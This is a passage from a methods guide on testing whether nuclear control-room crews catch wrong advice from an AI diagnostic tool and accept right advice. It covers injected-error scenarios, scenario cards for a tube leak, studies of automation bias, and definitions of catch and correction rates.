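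The demonstrations used demanding events. Idaho National Laboratory's *Human Factors and Technical Considerations for a Computerized Operator Support System Prototype* includes a scenario in which reactor coolant leaks outside the containment building. The crew has to deal with the leak very quickly or shut down the reactor, and the prototype displays the information and controls needed to succeed. The laboratory's *Staying Ahead of the Curve* (2024) mentions a similar leak and a failed pump seal, in an account of work with operators from Palo Verde, a nuclear plant in Arizona.

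These accounts describe plant faults, and none mentions a run in which the prototype gave wrong advice. They show that a laboratory can put a diagnostic tool in front of licensed crews during a realistic emergency, which is most of the practical work needed to test whether crews catch wrong advice. *Staying Ahead of the Curve* says the main hurdle to adoption will be convincing regulators that the system won't distract operators. That concern is reasonable, but a tool can mislead operators without distracting them.

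The Idaho simulator would also allow a comparison with crews working without the tool. According to *Nuclear reactor crew evaluation of a computerized operator support system HMI*, the simulator's panels are large touchscreens, so researchers could compare the prototype with the plant's existing analogue controls. That evaluation involved two crews of three operators. Two crews can give designers useful comments, but if both caught an error, that would be weak evidence that most crews would.

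In a larger study outside the nuclear industry, *Exploring the Influence of Human System Interfaces*, Amazu, Mietkiewicz and colleagues (2024) had 92 volunteers handle three safety-related events in a simulated formaldehyde plant. Four equal groups used different combinations of alarms and procedures. Some had paper procedures, some had on-screen procedures, and some had an AI system that recommended what to do. The volunteers with paper procedures and prioritised alarms rated their procedures slightly more helpful, on average, than the other groups did.

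Amazu and colleagues mainly varied the type of procedure, the alarm design and the resulting display. They didn't list the correctness of the AI's advice as a variable, so comparing the groups can't provide a catch rate. The volunteers' ratings can't provide one either, since people may find a tool helpful without noticing its mistakes. But the study's design is a useful model because it gave different groups the same plant events with different kinds of support. Researchers could add a group whose AI system is sometimes wrong.

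### What regulators ask for

NRC staff use the agency's guide to judge applications, though it is not legally binding. It says they should review a validation whenever a modification may change operators' tasks, make those tasks more demanding, or interfere with existing displays and procedures. A tool that diagnoses faults during an emergency would almost certainly meet these criteria. A tool that only searches old maintenance records might not need validation, since the guide lets applicants skip it for minor changes that are unlikely to affect workload or errors.

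The guide's list of failures doesn't specifically mention wrong advice from a working tool. An applicant could plausibly include it under failed automation, or as a situation designed to cause human errors, but could also omit it and still appear to have covered the list. In 2024 the nuclear regulators of Canada, the United Kingdom and the United States published a joint paper on AI that covers human factors, but it offers general considerations rather than a test procedure.

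Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires developers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. It explicitly mentions the danger of automation bias, and requires that the people in charge be able to disregard or override the system's output. The Act originally applied these duties to most high-risk systems from August 2026, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them, to December 2027 at the latest for uses such as critical infrastructure.

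Morey and colleagues criticise Article 14 because it calls for human oversight without examining how AI affects the overseers' decisions. This is a little unfair, since the article does tell developers to help people stay aware of automation bias. But awareness is a weak safeguard, as Skitka's students had been warned about their aid and still followed most of its wrong directives. A developer could give operators a warning and an override button without measuring how often they use the button when the tool is wrong.

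## Building scenarios in which the AI is wrong

To measure how often operators override a tool when it is wrong, testers have to deliberately insert wrong outputs, called injected errors, for which they know the correct answers. Testers largely control how hard these errors are to catch, and each choice can make a crew look better or worse than it is.

### What kind of error?

The leak example has mostly used a wrong diagnosis, but a decision-support tool can fail in at least five other ways.

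| Type of error | In the leak example | What the crew has to do |
|---|---|---|
| Missed event | The tool reports nothing while the leak grows | Notice the rise without an alert |
| False alarm | The tool reports a leak when the recalibration really did shift the reading | Find that the other instruments haven't moved |
| Wrong diagnosis | The tool blames the recalibration for a real leak | Find evidence of the leak and reject the explanation |
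| Right diagnosis, wrong action | The tool identifies a leak of 8 gallons a day but recommends only normal monitoring | Compare the recommendation with the procedure |
| Outdated advice | The tool recommends normal monitoring because the leak was 4 gallons a day a few minutes ago | Check how old the data are |
| Omission from a summary | A fluent summary of the shift mentions the recalibration but not the rise in condenser gas | Notice that something is missing |

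A crew that catches one type of AI error well may be bad at catching another. Skitka's students followed wrong directives more often than they missed events the aid hadn't announced, and in the Halden tests of computerised procedures, operators noticed wrong crosses but missed wrong ticks. A test made up only of false alarms would probably overstate how well the crew catches wrong advice, because an alarm prompts people to check their instruments anyway.

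Omissions from summaries are a newer problem, and they can occur even when the rest of the summary is accurate. Shin (2026), in *The inattentional gap in task conditioned AI models*, gave four language models 64 written radiology cases, each describing a lung nodule and a second, dangerous finding. The models reported the second finding almost every time when asked for all significant findings, but in only 8% to 53% of cases, depending on the model, when asked for a detailed work-up of the nodule. An operator who asks a tool to explain one radiation monitor could get a similarly narrow answer. The effect was weaker in driving scenarios, and across seven models it ranged from minimal to complete, so testers should measure it in the tool they plan to use.

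Experiments have mostly neglected errors that arise when the tool is sound but the plant or the data is faulty. In *The Failure to Grasp Automation Failure* (2024), Skraaning and Jamieson use three aviation events to argue against defining automation failure too narrowly. They propose a broader classification, which Skraaning has since summarised. An elementary failure is a fault in the automation itself, such as a programming error or a loss of power. A systemic failure arises from how the automation interacts with its surroundings. For example, a faulty sensor may feed it bad data, or it may work as designed in conditions its designers never planned for.

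Skraaning and Jamieson also include breakdowns between people and automation, such as a tool that changes mode without making this clear, and mistakes by operators and their organisations, such as poor training. In a reply to commentaries on their paper, they cite a review of driving research in which Kanaan and Donmez sorted 93 failure events into these categories. Only two of the studies used a systemic failure.

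The leak tool could have several kinds of systemic failure. It might give advice during start-up after being trained on data recorded at full power. With a larger leak, the plant automatically pumps in more water to replace what it loses, so a tool that relied on the coolant level might miss the leak at first.

### Where the error comes from

The most realistic errors to use in a scenario are ones the tool makes itself. Testers can collect them by running the tool on simulated events whose causes they have set and saving the wrong answers. This takes many runs if the tool is accurate. If it makes one mistake in 1,000 cases, testers need about 20,000 cases to collect 20 mistakes, and those 20 might not include any that involve the event they want to test.

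Errors that operators have reported are easier to collect, but somebody has already noticed them, so a test built from them will make crews look better at catching errors than they are. Shin's method avoids this bias for omissions. Testers can ask the tool an open question and a narrow one about the same case, then keep the cases in which only the open answer mentions the danger.

A language model may answer the same question differently each time, so testers should replay a saved answer if they want every crew to see the same error. With a saved answer, though, the tool can't explain its advice when an operator asks. A live model can, but it may also correct the error, which would end the test early.

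Corrupting the tool's inputs avoids part of this problem. In the leak example, testers could freeze the condenser-gas reading that goes to the tool while keeping the crew's own display live. The tool would then receive a rising reading from a recalibrated monitor and a flat one from an independent monitor. Those data reasonably support the conclusion that the recalibration caused the rise, and the tool can continue to justify that conclusion if the crew asks questions.

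Testers have less control over the result, though, because the model may detect the frozen value or identify the leak despite it. They should run the model on the corrupted data many times before the first crew arrives. If it makes the intended mistake only sometimes, they can replay one of its wrong answers and use the live model only for follow-up questions.

Testers who write the wrong output themselves get the most control. Festor, Nagendran and colleagues (2025), in *Safety of human-AI cooperative decision-making within intensive care*, did this for 38 intensive care doctors in a simulated ward. Each doctor examined six patients with sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, and prescribed doses of two treatments before and after seeing an AI's recommendation. The AI was fictitious, and two of its six recommendations were unsafe. The doctors said they would stop 83% of the unsafe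 recommendations and 29% of the safe ones if the system were about to carry them out automatically. Including cases in which the doctor asked for a senior opinion raises the figure for unsafe recommendations to 92%.

These doctors did much better than most participants in other studies, but their task may have been easier. Nobody knows the best dose for a given patient with sepsis, so Festor and colleagues used extreme doses to be sure the unsafe recommendations were wrong. They acknowledge that this could have inflated the result. After an unsafe recommendation, the doctors whose gaze they tracked looked more at the AI's screen but no more at the patient's chart or monitor. The study may therefore have tested doctors' ability to recognise a dangerous dose more than their tendency to check a believable one.

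A companion paper, *Eye tracking insights into physician behaviour*, reports that other doctors tried the cases first and agreed with the safe and unsafe labels 93% of the time. Such agreement helps establish the correct answer, but if testers keep only the errors that experts readily agree on, they may throw out the subtle ones. The correct answer is easier to establish for the leak, because the testers set its cause and don't need a panel to tell them that the tool is wrong.

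An error that testers write also has to be one the tool could plausibly make. Adelard's *Characterisation of safety of AI technologies and AI framework* (2026), a report for the UK's nuclear regulator, notes that different types of AI fail in different ways. A classifier, which sorts data into fixed categories, may consistently favour a wrong category, but it doesn't invent facts as a language model can. Details on the screen can also give the crew a hint, for example if the tool normally reports 90% confidence but the testers' error shows 55%. Testers can avoid this by copying the confidence figures that accompany the tool's real mistakes.

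Whichever method they choose, testers should give the error a cause that the crew could recognize. Skraaning and Jamieson quote Loft's criticism of most experiments on automation, including Loft's own. Participants face a fixed number of failures at random moments, so they can learn only how often the automation fails. In aviation and defence, Loft has seen people learn the circumstances in which it fails. An experienced crew may know that its tool is unreliable after work on an instrument and check it more carefully that day. Random errors remove this advantage and can make the crew seem worse at catching errors than it is.

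Corrupted input is probably the best starting point for the leak, because it gives the error a realistic cause and leaves the crew with good evidence that the advice is wrong. Written errors are more useful for rare and serious events where nobody has yet seen the tool fail.

### Could the crew have found out?

Before using an injected error, testers should list every independent indication that contradicts it, along with where and when the crew can see each one. An indication is independent if it doesn't rely on the same faulty data as the tool. If the list is empty, the run tests the design of the control room rather than the crew.

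In the crashes of two Boeing 737 MAX airliners, an automatic system pushed the nose down because a faulty sensor indicated that the aircraft was close to a stall, according to *Framing Automation and Human Error* (van Paassen, Landman and colleagues, 2024). The sensor had indicated this since the start of the flight, while the aircraft accelerated and climbed normally. A person who could see the signal would have concluded that the sensor was broken, but the pilots' instruments didn't display it. The same fault also set off many other alarms. If pilots in a simulator failed to identify the faulty sensor under these conditions, the cockpit would be the first thing to fix.

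The Halden experiments on ruptured steam generator tubes are a good model for the list. An NRC report describes how 14 licensed crews lowered the pressure in the reactor through a relief valve, which then stayed slightly open when they tried to close it. The indicator correctly showed the valve as open for half of the crews and wrongly showed it as closed for the other half.

The crews with the false indicator could still discover the leak, because pressure in the reactor would not recover as it should, and the temperature and level would keep rising in the tank that collects the valve's discharge. The researchers had worked out these signs in advance. Because they changed only the indicator, they could also compare how crews handled the same fault with and without misleading information. Testers of an AI tool could similarly show some crews the condenser-gas reading on the main screen and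 others the same reading on a page they have to open. Any difference between the groups would suggest how much the position of the evidence matters.

A list made at a desk may be too optimistic, so testers should check it with a few experienced operators who won't take part in the main test. Testers can show these operators the wrong output, warn them that it may be wrong, and give them as much time as a crew would have. If the operators still can't find the error, the scenario isn't a fair test of the crew. If they spot it before looking at any instrument, the scenario probably tests common sense more than checking. The crews who work without the tool provide another check, because they can find the leak only if the simulator gives them enough evidence.

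Adelard warns that some AI errors, such as a wrong but highly plausible output, produce no visible symptom. Testers shouldn't count an error that nobody can detect against the crew's catch rate, but they should report it separately because it could still cause an accident. The designers can then add an independent reading or stop using the tool for that decision.

### When the error appears

The first injected error needs a long run of correct outputs before it, which is hard to fit into a short session. Festor and colleagues had 45 minutes with each doctor. The first recommendation was always safe, but two of the other five were unsafe. One safe recommendation may have shown the doctors how the system worked, but it was hardly enough to make them stop checking.

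A four-hour control-room run should contain at most one serious injected error. A run with six would produce six times as much data, but once the crew has caught one error, the rest will show more about how it treats a tool it distrusts than about how it treats one it relies on.

A crew that expects a trick may reject good advice as well as bad. This may be one reason Festor and colleagues' doctors stopped 29% of the safe recommendations. The researchers had told them that the AI had done well on past data but that nobody had yet tested it prospectively, on new patients. After each recommendation, they also asked whether the doctor would stop it, a reminder that it might need stopping. Some of the disagreement may have been reasonable, since doctors differ about the right dose. But if a crew catches 90% of injected errors while rejecting 30% of correct outputs, testers should suspect that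 it has come to distrust the tool's advice in general.

Operators on different shifts know each other, so the first crew can also tell later crews about the error. Testers should ask each crew to keep the details private until the last one has finished. Scheduling the crews close together helps, as does placing the error in a different event for some of them.

### What to tell the crew

Testers can keep the error secret without lying. They can say that any equipment in the simulator may fail, which licensed crews already expect, and that they will explain some details only at the end. They should also say who will see the results and promise that a missed error won't count against anyone's licence. An operator who fears for their job may check everything twice, so the test won't show how they normally work.

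Testers need to take more care with what they say about the tool's accuracy. A claim like the 96% accuracy quoted in the heart-sound study may encourage people to rely on the tool more than they would at work. If operators already know the tool's real accuracy, testers can repeat it. They shouldn't invent a higher figure to make the crew trust the tool, or a lower one to make the crew careful.

Testers should debrief the crew after its last run. They should start with questions, because operators who have already been told about the errors may falsely remember suspecting them. Testers can ask when anyone first doubted the tool, which reading caused the doubt, and whether the crew expected a trick. Then they should identify every injected error and show where the contradicting evidence was.

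Festor and colleagues told all the doctors in their study that the recommendations had not come from a real AI, so that the experience wouldn't bias their later views of such systems. This matters even more in a plant, where operators may use the real tool on their next shift. Seeing one serious error in four hours could make them greatly overestimate how often the tool fails. A crew that caught the error easily might become overconfident about catching the next one. Testers should therefore tell crews what they know about how often the real tool makes mistakes and whether those mistakes are harder to spot than the one in the test.

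### A scenario card for the leak

The card below combines these choices, using the frozen condenser-gas reading. Its times, in hours and minutes from the start of the run, are illustrative. A real plant would take them from its own procedures and instructors.

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Question | Does the crew catch a wrong diagnosis on a quiet shift? |
| Plant state | Full power, with no other faults. The steam-line monitor shows a leak of 2 gallons a day. The log notes that technicians recalibrated it this morning |
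| True cause | A growing crack in one tube. The leak starts to rise at 2:00 and reaches 8 gallons a day at 2:30 and 12 at 3:30. The crack then opens further and sets off an alarm |
| Before the error | The tool gives ten correct outputs on routine matters |
| Source of the error | At 2:00, testers freeze the condenser-gas reading that goes to the tool. The crew's displays stay live |
| Wrong output, at 2:30 | "The rise on the steam-line monitor is due to this morning's recalibration. Condenser gas is steady. Log the monitor for maintenance and continue normal monitoring." |
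| Evidence: steam-line trend | On the main screen from 2:15. The reading keeps climbing, whereas a recalibration should shift it once |
| Evidence: condenser-gas monitor | On the radiation page, which the crew has to open, from 2:20. It has risen by a similar amount |
| Evidence: chemistry sample | By telephone, 30 minutes after the crew orders it |
| Latest useful moment | 3:00 |
| Scoring rule | Caught: by 3:00, the crew states that the leak may be real, orders a sample, and does not record the recalibration as the cause. Late: it does all this between 3:00 and 3:30. Missed: anything else |
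| End of run | 3:45 |

Test designers can find the latest useful moment by working backwards. The crack opens at 3:30 and a sample takes 30 minutes, so the crew has to order one by 3:00 to have the result before then. In the Halden experiments, the researchers set their limits by adding up the time that trained crews normally need. They allowed a few minutes to notice the rupture, eight to ten to work through the first procedure, five to isolate the damaged steam generator, and a few more for ordinary differences between crews. The limit was 20 minutes for a simple rupture and 25 for one masked by a broken steam line, though the researchers acknowledged that these limits weren't exact.

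Almost every crew would meet a deadline of 3:45, because the alarm at 3:30 would reveal the leak, but a crew that sensibly waited for a second reading would miss a deadline of 2:35.

Moving the evidence would have a similar effect. If the live condenser-gas reading were right beside the tool's claim that it was steady, most crews would probably notice the conflict. If testers froze the crew's display as well, the crew would have to catch the error from the steam-line trend or order a sample with little reason to. The wrong output would be the same in both versions, but the catch rates would not be comparable.

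The scoring rule can also be manipulated. Adelard distinguishes between problem detection, which is suspecting that something may be wrong, and error detection, which is realising that there is an error. Suppose 12 crews run the scenario. By 3:00, five have met every condition for a catch. Another three have ordered a sample as a precaution but recorded the recalibration as the cause. Two recognise the leak and order a sample between 3:00 and 3:30, and the last two recognise it only when the alarm sounds.

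Under the card's rule, the catch rate is 5 out of 12, or 42%. Counting the three precautionary samples raises it to 67%, and adding the two late crews raises it to 83%. There is a reasonable case for counting the samples, since the results would have exposed the leak before the crack opened. But those crews had accepted the tool's explanation, and on a busier shift they might not have bothered with a sample. Testers should choose a rule before the first run and record when each crew first voiced doubt, ordered a sample and rejected the diagnosis, so that others can apply a different rule.

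## Building scenarios in which the crew is wrong and the AI is right

A crew could pass every test that injects errors into the tool's advice by rejecting any advice that contradicted its own view. But when the crew was wrong, it would also reject advice that could have corrected its mistake. To find out whether a crew does this, testers have to lead it into a mistake and then give it correct advice.

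A test with only injected errors could teach crews to reject surprising advice, because they would learn that it is always wrong. Testers should mix runs in which the AI is wrong with runs in which the crew is wrong, and change the order from crew to crew, so that surprising advice is about as likely to be right as wrong.

### The Überlingen collision

On the night of 1 July 2002, a Russian Tupolev airliner and a Boeing 757 cargo plane were approaching each other at the same altitude near Überlingen in southern Germany. Both carried TCAS, a collision-avoidance system that detects nearby aircraft and calls out an instruction to climb or descend. The air traffic controller, who was covering two workstations alone, noticed the danger late and told the Tupolev's crew to descend. About seven seconds later, TCAS instructed the Tupolev's crew to climb and the Boeing's crew to descend.

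The Tupolev's copilot pointed out that the TCAS instruction was to climb, but a senior pilot replied that the controller was guiding them down, and the crew kept descending. The Boeing's pilots followed their own TCAS instruction and descended too. The two aircraft collided, killing all 71 people on board.

Germany's air accident investigators reported in 2004 that the Tupolev's crew had acted against the TCAS instruction. They also blamed the international rules and the operating manuals, which were incomplete and partly contradictory about what pilots should do. The crew had reason to trust the controller, who could normally see more of the traffic than they could, and they had only seconds to decide.

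Training in scepticism towards automation would not have helped this crew. A simulator test in which a trusted person gave a wrong instruction just before the system gave the right one might have revealed the problem. Under international rules, pilots must now follow TCAS when it conflicts with a controller. A nuclear plant can't adopt such a simple rule for a diagnostic tool that is sometimes wrong, so its crews have to judge each case.

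### How often people refuse right advice

A single accident can't show how common such refusals are. In the dermatology study by Chanda and colleagues, physicians whose first answer was wrong failed to switch to the model's correct one about 36% of the time.

*Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment in which radiologists also made too little use of good advice. The 227 radiologists estimated the probability of disease from chest X-rays, sometimes with access to an AI's estimate. Judged against a panel of five specialists, the AI was more accurate than 78% of the radiologists, so most of them could have improved by copying it. When they saw the AI's estimates, they moved their own towards them, but on average they became no more accurate.

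The researchers attribute this partly to the low weight that the radiologists gave the AI. If the AI's reading justifies multiplying the odds of disease by ten, someone who gives it a weight of 1 will do so. In a later paper, some of the same researchers put the radiologists' weight on the AI at 0.26, which would multiply the odds by only 10^0.26, or about 1.8. The radiologists gave their own reading a weight of 0.87.

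The radiologists also mistakenly treated the AI's reading and their own as independent evidence, although both came from the same X-ray. Simply telling them to trust the AI more could therefore make some of their estimates worse. The AI's help already reduced their accuracy when the AI was uncertain.

The later paper, *Designing Human-AI Collaboration* (Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky, 2026), found a different reason for refusing good advice. Online participants judged whether statements were true, with the help of an AI's estimate and a link to a web search. When the AI put the chance that a statement was true below 33% or above 69%, people did worse than they would have by copying the AI's estimate. The main cause was overconfidence in their own judgement. When participants were certain that a statement was false, it was true 29% of the time. The researchers estimate that removing this overconfidence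 would have raised accuracy by 1.7 percentage points, while giving the AI's estimates their proper weight would have added only 0.1.

The researchers suggest that professionals may understand their own abilities but distrust outside advice, while amateurs may overrate themselves but be more open to it. If so, licensed operators may resemble the radiologists. But the two experiments also used different tasks and AIs, so this explanation is only a guess. *Learning from an Unknown DGP* (2026) also found that people held on to their first assessments when the AI was often more accurate, and its estimates suggest that they gave the AI more weight when they believed it was more accurate.

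Radiologists may also dismiss correct warnings in ordinary clinical work. *Human-AI Collaboration in Radiology* (2026) examined their use of an AI that looks for pulmonary embolism, a blood clot in the lungs. Follow-up scans supported the radiologists more often when they had diagnosed a clot that the AI had not reported than when they had dismissed one that it had. This is only indirect evidence that some of the dismissals were wrong, because patients who have another scan may not be typical.

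*What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) measured how often the same people followed wrong advice and refused right advice. The study compared 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, with 702 members of the public of similar age and education. Each participant classified pictures of aircraft as friendly or enemy, saw advice said to come from an AI or a human analyst, and could then change the answer. In the easier rounds with AI advice, the cadets followed wrong advice 3.9% of the time and the public 9.0%. The reported rates of refusing right advice were almost equal, at 44.4% for the cadets and 45.1% for the public. The researchers concluded that whatever protected the cadets from wrong advice had not made them more willing to accept right advice.

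The refusal rates are probably misleading, though. Each cadet had five easy rounds, and four of the nine randomly assigned conditions involved AI advice, so there should have been about 524 easy rounds with AI advice. The cadets' percentages are out of 516, so they seem to cover nearly all of these rounds, including those in which the advice was wrong. The "refusals" also seem to include rounds in which a cadet was right from the start, the AI agreed, and the cadet kept the same answer.

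The finding about wrong advice is better supported. When the researchers analysed only the rounds with wrong advice, they estimated that cadets followed it 8.3% of the time and the public 18.2%. But the cadets also changed their answers only about half as often as the public overall. They had less reason to change because they were better at the task, having answered 77% correctly in practice compared with the public's 52%. Some of their resistance to wrong advice may also have been a general reluctance to change their minds, and the researchers would need a sound measure of how cadets responded to right advice to find out.

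### Leading a competent crew into an error

Testers shouldn't instruct anyone to make a mistake. An operator who only pretends to blame the recalibration has no real belief for the tool to change, and colleagues may notice the acting. The scenario itself has to make the wrong explanation reasonable, at least for a while.

One way to build such a scenario is to hide a fault behind a bigger one. Andersen, Kozin and Maier (2018), in *Biased Decision Making in Realistic Extra-Procedural Nuclear Control Room Scenarios*, re-analysed recordings of five licensed crews in the Halden simulator. In one scenario, a tube in a steam generator began to leak slightly 12 minutes into the run. A tube in another steam generator began to leak at 20 minutes and had ruptured completely by 40 minutes. The crews needed to isolate both steam generators, but the large rupture made the small leak hard to see. Radiation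 from a rupture can also register on neighbouring monitors, which operators call shine.

Only two of the five crews recognised that both steam generators were damaged. Some crews first attributed the second generator's readings to shine, then decided that shine explained the first generator's readings instead. They had changed their minds about which generator was leaking, but still assumed that only one was. Two crews sent for samples that could have shown whether both were leaking, but never followed up.

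Andersen and colleagues see this as confirmation bias, the tendency to look for evidence that supports an existing belief and to discount the rest. But the crews' mistake was reasonable. There really had been only one leak for eight minutes, shine is common, and the pressure in the steam generator with the small leak was stable for long periods. The simulated plant also differed from the crews' own. The researchers call their analysis exploratory, so it is better evidence that this scenario misleads good crews than of why it does.

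*International HRA Empirical Study*, by Bye, Lois and colleagues, describes the tube ruptures that Halden researchers used to test human reliability methods. Each crew faced a plain version, in which radiation alarms sounded almost immediately, and one in which a broken steam line masked the rupture. If a crew handles the plain version well but misses the masked rupture, the masking is a more likely reason than a lack of skill. An AI test could use the same two scenarios and add the tool's correct diagnosis to the masked one.

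A procedure that fits the situation poorly can mislead a crew too. In the other scenario that Andersen and colleagues analysed, reactor coolant was leaking from places that the crew could not isolate. The procedures did not require crews to look for the leaks, although an expert thought it best to. Two crews searched hard, one made a limited attempt and two did not search. Searching did not noticeably slow the crews' progress through the procedures.

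If the crew in such a scenario refuses the tool's correct advice to look for the leak, the refusal is harder to interpret. The crew may have misjudged the plant's condition, or may be obeying a rule to follow the written procedure. Testers should find out beforehand whether the plant's rules allow the crew to act on the advice. If they don't, the plant should resolve the conflict before the test. Aviation resolved a similar conflict only after the Überlingen collision.

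For the leaking tube, the simplest method is the misleading handover from the test plan. Ideally, what the outgoing supervisor says about the recalibrated monitor is true. The recalibration could have slightly raised the reading before the leak began to grow, so the incoming crew starts with a correct explanation that later becomes inadequate. An invented story might make operators suspicious of everything else testers tell them.

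Before the main test, a few experienced operators should try the scenario without the tool. If hardly any of them blame the recalibration, the handover needs to be more persuasive. If they still blame it after looking at the condenser-gas monitor, the evidence is too weak, and crews could accept the tool's advice only by trusting it blindly.

Testers also need to run the tool on the same scenario, because whatever misleads the crew may mislead the tool. A language model that reads the shift log might also blame the recalibration. If a tool is right in 95% of all cases but only 60% of those that mislead crews, even a crew that always took its advice would be corrected in only 60% of the cases where it needed help. Testers can replay a saved correct answer to study the crew's reaction, but they should report how often the tool produces that answer by itself.

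### Right advice that doesn't reach a decision

Two of the Halden crews happened to receive correct information after they had settled on a wrong explanation. One crew had asked a field operator, played by the researchers, about the steam generator with the small leak, but had not opened the valves needed to take a sample. The field operator later called to report radiation in both steam generators, and the crew promptly began to isolate the second one.

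In another crew, the reactor operator and the shift technical advisor several times suggested checking the same steam generator. The unit supervisor disagreed, and the crew soon dropped the idea. This crew had the lowest performance score of the five.

The field operator reported a reading, whereas the colleagues could only suggest looking for one. These are only two crews, but the contrast suggests that a tool that cites the condenser-gas reading might persuade a crew more easily than one that just names a leak. The advice may also convince two operators but have no effect because the supervisor rejects it, much as the copilot's remark did not change the Tupolev's course. Testers should record who accepted the advice as well as what the crew finally did.

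### Recording what the crew believed

The correction rate includes only crews that started out wrong, so testers need to know what each crew believed just before the advice appeared. They can ask, but asking may change the result, because stating a view can make people defend it or prompt them to recheck the instruments.

Kahn and colleagues recorded each participant's first answer and displayed it again beside the advice. This makes a change of mind easy to measure, but the reminder may have encouraged people to stick to their answers. Asking for a first judgement can also affect performance. In the heart-sound study by Schlicker and colleagues, physicians who gave their own judgement first did worse with a failing AI than those who saw its advice straight away.

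Agarwal and colleagues dealt with the problem with three designs in their X-ray experiment. Some radiologists saw different patients with and without the AI. Others saw the same patients under every condition, with at least two weeks between repeats so that they would forget the earlier readings. A third group assessed each patient without the AI and later with it. The researchers found no evidence that the order affected the quality of the diagnoses, although radiologists became faster with practice.

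Testers can't easily use the repeated-case design with crews, because a crew would remember a four-hour emergency much longer than a radiologist remembers one X-ray among 60. They can still record the crew's view before the advice appears, if asking for it is part of normal work. For example, someone playing the plant's duty manager could phone at fixed times in every run and ask what is happening and what the crew plans to do. The caller should not ask whether the crew is sure. To check whether the call itself changes behaviour, testers could omit it for half of the crews working without the tool and compare how often the two halves find the leak.

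Testers can also estimate the tool's effect by running the scenario with crews who don't have it. If 8 of 12 such crews still blame the recalibration at the deadline, and only 3 of 12 comparable crews with the tool do, the tool seems to have prevented about five mistakes. Testers don't have to ask the crews with the tool what they think before they see its advice. But they can't tell from this comparison which crews changed their minds, and with groups this small, a few unusually good crews could produce much of the difference.

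Testers can also work out what a crew believed from what its members said to each other. At Halden, the best crew in the tube-leak scenario spoke of a "ruptured steam generator or generators", while other crews soon referred to just one. Silence is harder to interpret, because an operator who says nothing may agree with the supervisor or may have private doubts.

People who interpret the recordings can also find what they expect. In *Auditable Human-Agent Teams for Autonomous X-ray Experimentation*, Luthra, Pandolfi and colleagues (2026) offer a good model for avoiding this. They analysed transcripts of a scientist working with several AI agents. Their raters, mostly language models, labelled the purpose of each message without knowing who had sent it. The researchers then linked each correction to the original mistake, to the message in which someone first caught it, and to the message that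 reported the fix. They counted a link only if at least two of three verifiers agreed.

Between 59% and 68% of the error corrections in that study involved more than one participant. Corrections in a control room could easily be shared too, as when the tool identifies a leak, an operator finds the condenser-gas reading and the supervisor changes the plan. Attributing such a correction entirely to the tool would overstate what it could do with a less attentive crew.

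Raters could read a transcript of a crew's conversation that stops just before the advice appears and judge which explanation the crew favours, without knowing what the tool said next. It is probably best to combine this with the routine phone call, because the crew gives its official position on the call and the transcript may show disagreement behind it. A comparison group of crews without the tool is still needed, since some crews would have corrected themselves without the advice.

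### Crews that don't make the mistake

Some crews will suspect a leak despite the misleading handover. Testers should keep those runs and group them with the others in which tool and crew are both right, rather than give the crew stronger misleading hints until it changes its mind. These runs show whether correct advice wastes the crew's time or leads it to abandon a correct view. They don't count towards the correction rate.

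Some crews won't have settled on an explanation. The best crew in the Halden tube-leak scenario never committed to a single one, which was a large part of its success. Testers should put undecided crews in a separate category, because counting them as wrong would make the tool look better at correcting mistakes than it is.

Leaving out the crews that were right may also bias the sample. The crews that blame the recalibration may be less skilled than the others or more inclined to trust a supervisor, so their correction rate may not apply to every crew at the plant. Testers should report how many crews made the mistake and how many of those recovered. They should also compare all the crews that had the tool with all the crews that did not, whatever each crew believed at first.

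If too few crews make the mistake, testers can strengthen the handover for a new set of crews and report the two versions separately. They shouldn't delay the AI's advice until a crew makes the mistake, because a crew that made it later would have less time to recover before the crack opens.

Giving the diagnosis at a fixed time also misses one benefit of a fast tool, which in normal use might identify the leak before the crew had formed any view, and so prevent the mistake instead of correcting it. In some runs, the tool should therefore give its diagnosis as soon as it is ready. Comparing these runs with those of crews that have no tool would show the benefit of early advice.

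### A scenario card for the crew's error

The card below uses the same leak and times as the card for the AI's error, so testers can compare the results.

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Question | Does a crew that blames the recalibration change its mind when the tool correctly reports a leak? |
| Plant state | Full power, with no other faults. The steam-line monitor shows a leak of 2 gallons a day |
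| True cause | A growing crack in one tube. The leak starts to rise at 2:00, and the reading reaches 8 gallons a day at 2:30 and 12 at 3:30. The crack then opens further and sets off an alarm |
| Source of the crew's error | The outgoing supervisor says that the monitor has been reading high since technicians recalibrated it. This is true, because the recalibration raised the reading from 1 to 2 gallons a day |
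| Before the advice | The tool gives ten correct outputs on routine matters |
| Record of the crew's view | The duty manager makes routine status calls at 0:30, 1:30 and 2:25. Raters also judge the crew's view from its conversation up to 2:30 |
| Tool's data | Live readings from every instrument |
| Right output, at 2:30 | "The rise on the steam-line monitor is probably a tube leak. Condenser gas has risen by a similar amount. Treat the reading as real." |
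| Evidence the crew can check | The steam-line trend on the main screen, the condenser-gas monitor on the radiation page, and a chemistry sample that takes 30 minutes |
| Latest useful moment | 3:00 |
| Who counts | Crews that blame the recalibration at 2:25 and have not changed their minds by 2:30. Undecided crews and crews that already suspect a leak go into separate categories |
| Scoring rule | Corrected: by 3:00, the crew states that the leak may be real, orders a sample, and does not record the recalibration as the cause. Late: it does all this between 3:00 and 3:30. Not corrected: anything else |
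| Comparison | Crews without the tool get the same handover, phone calls and deadline |
| End of run | 3:45 |

Suppose 12 crews run this scenario with the tool and 12 without it, and 8 crews in each group blame the recalibration just before 2:30. By 3:00, 6 of the 8 with the tool have met the conditions for a correction, so the correction rate is 75%. In the other group, 2 of the 8 have found the leak by themselves. The tool therefore seems to have caused the correction in about half of the crews that started wrong, not three quarters.

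Testers should also record what each corrected crew looked at before it changed its mind. If four of the six accepted the diagnosis without opening the radiation page, they reached the right answer by trusting the tool. They might well have accepted the recalibration explanation if the tool had offered that instead.

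## Scoring the runs and deciding how many are enough

Testers use the scenario cards to sort each run into a category, such as caught, late or not corrected. They then have to turn those categories into rates and decide how much they can conclude from a rate based on a dozen crews.

### The basic rates

Three fractions cover most of what a test has to report:

catch rate = wrong outputs caught / all wrong outputs

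false rejection rate = correct outputs rejected / all correct outputs

correction rate = crews that adopted correct advice after starting wrong / all crews that started wrong and received correct advice

Testers need to define a rejection as carefully as a catch. A crew that orders a sample to confirm a correct diagnosis has checked the advice, not rejected it. A reasonable rule is to count a rejection when the crew records a different cause, or when its doubts delay action until it is too late to be useful.

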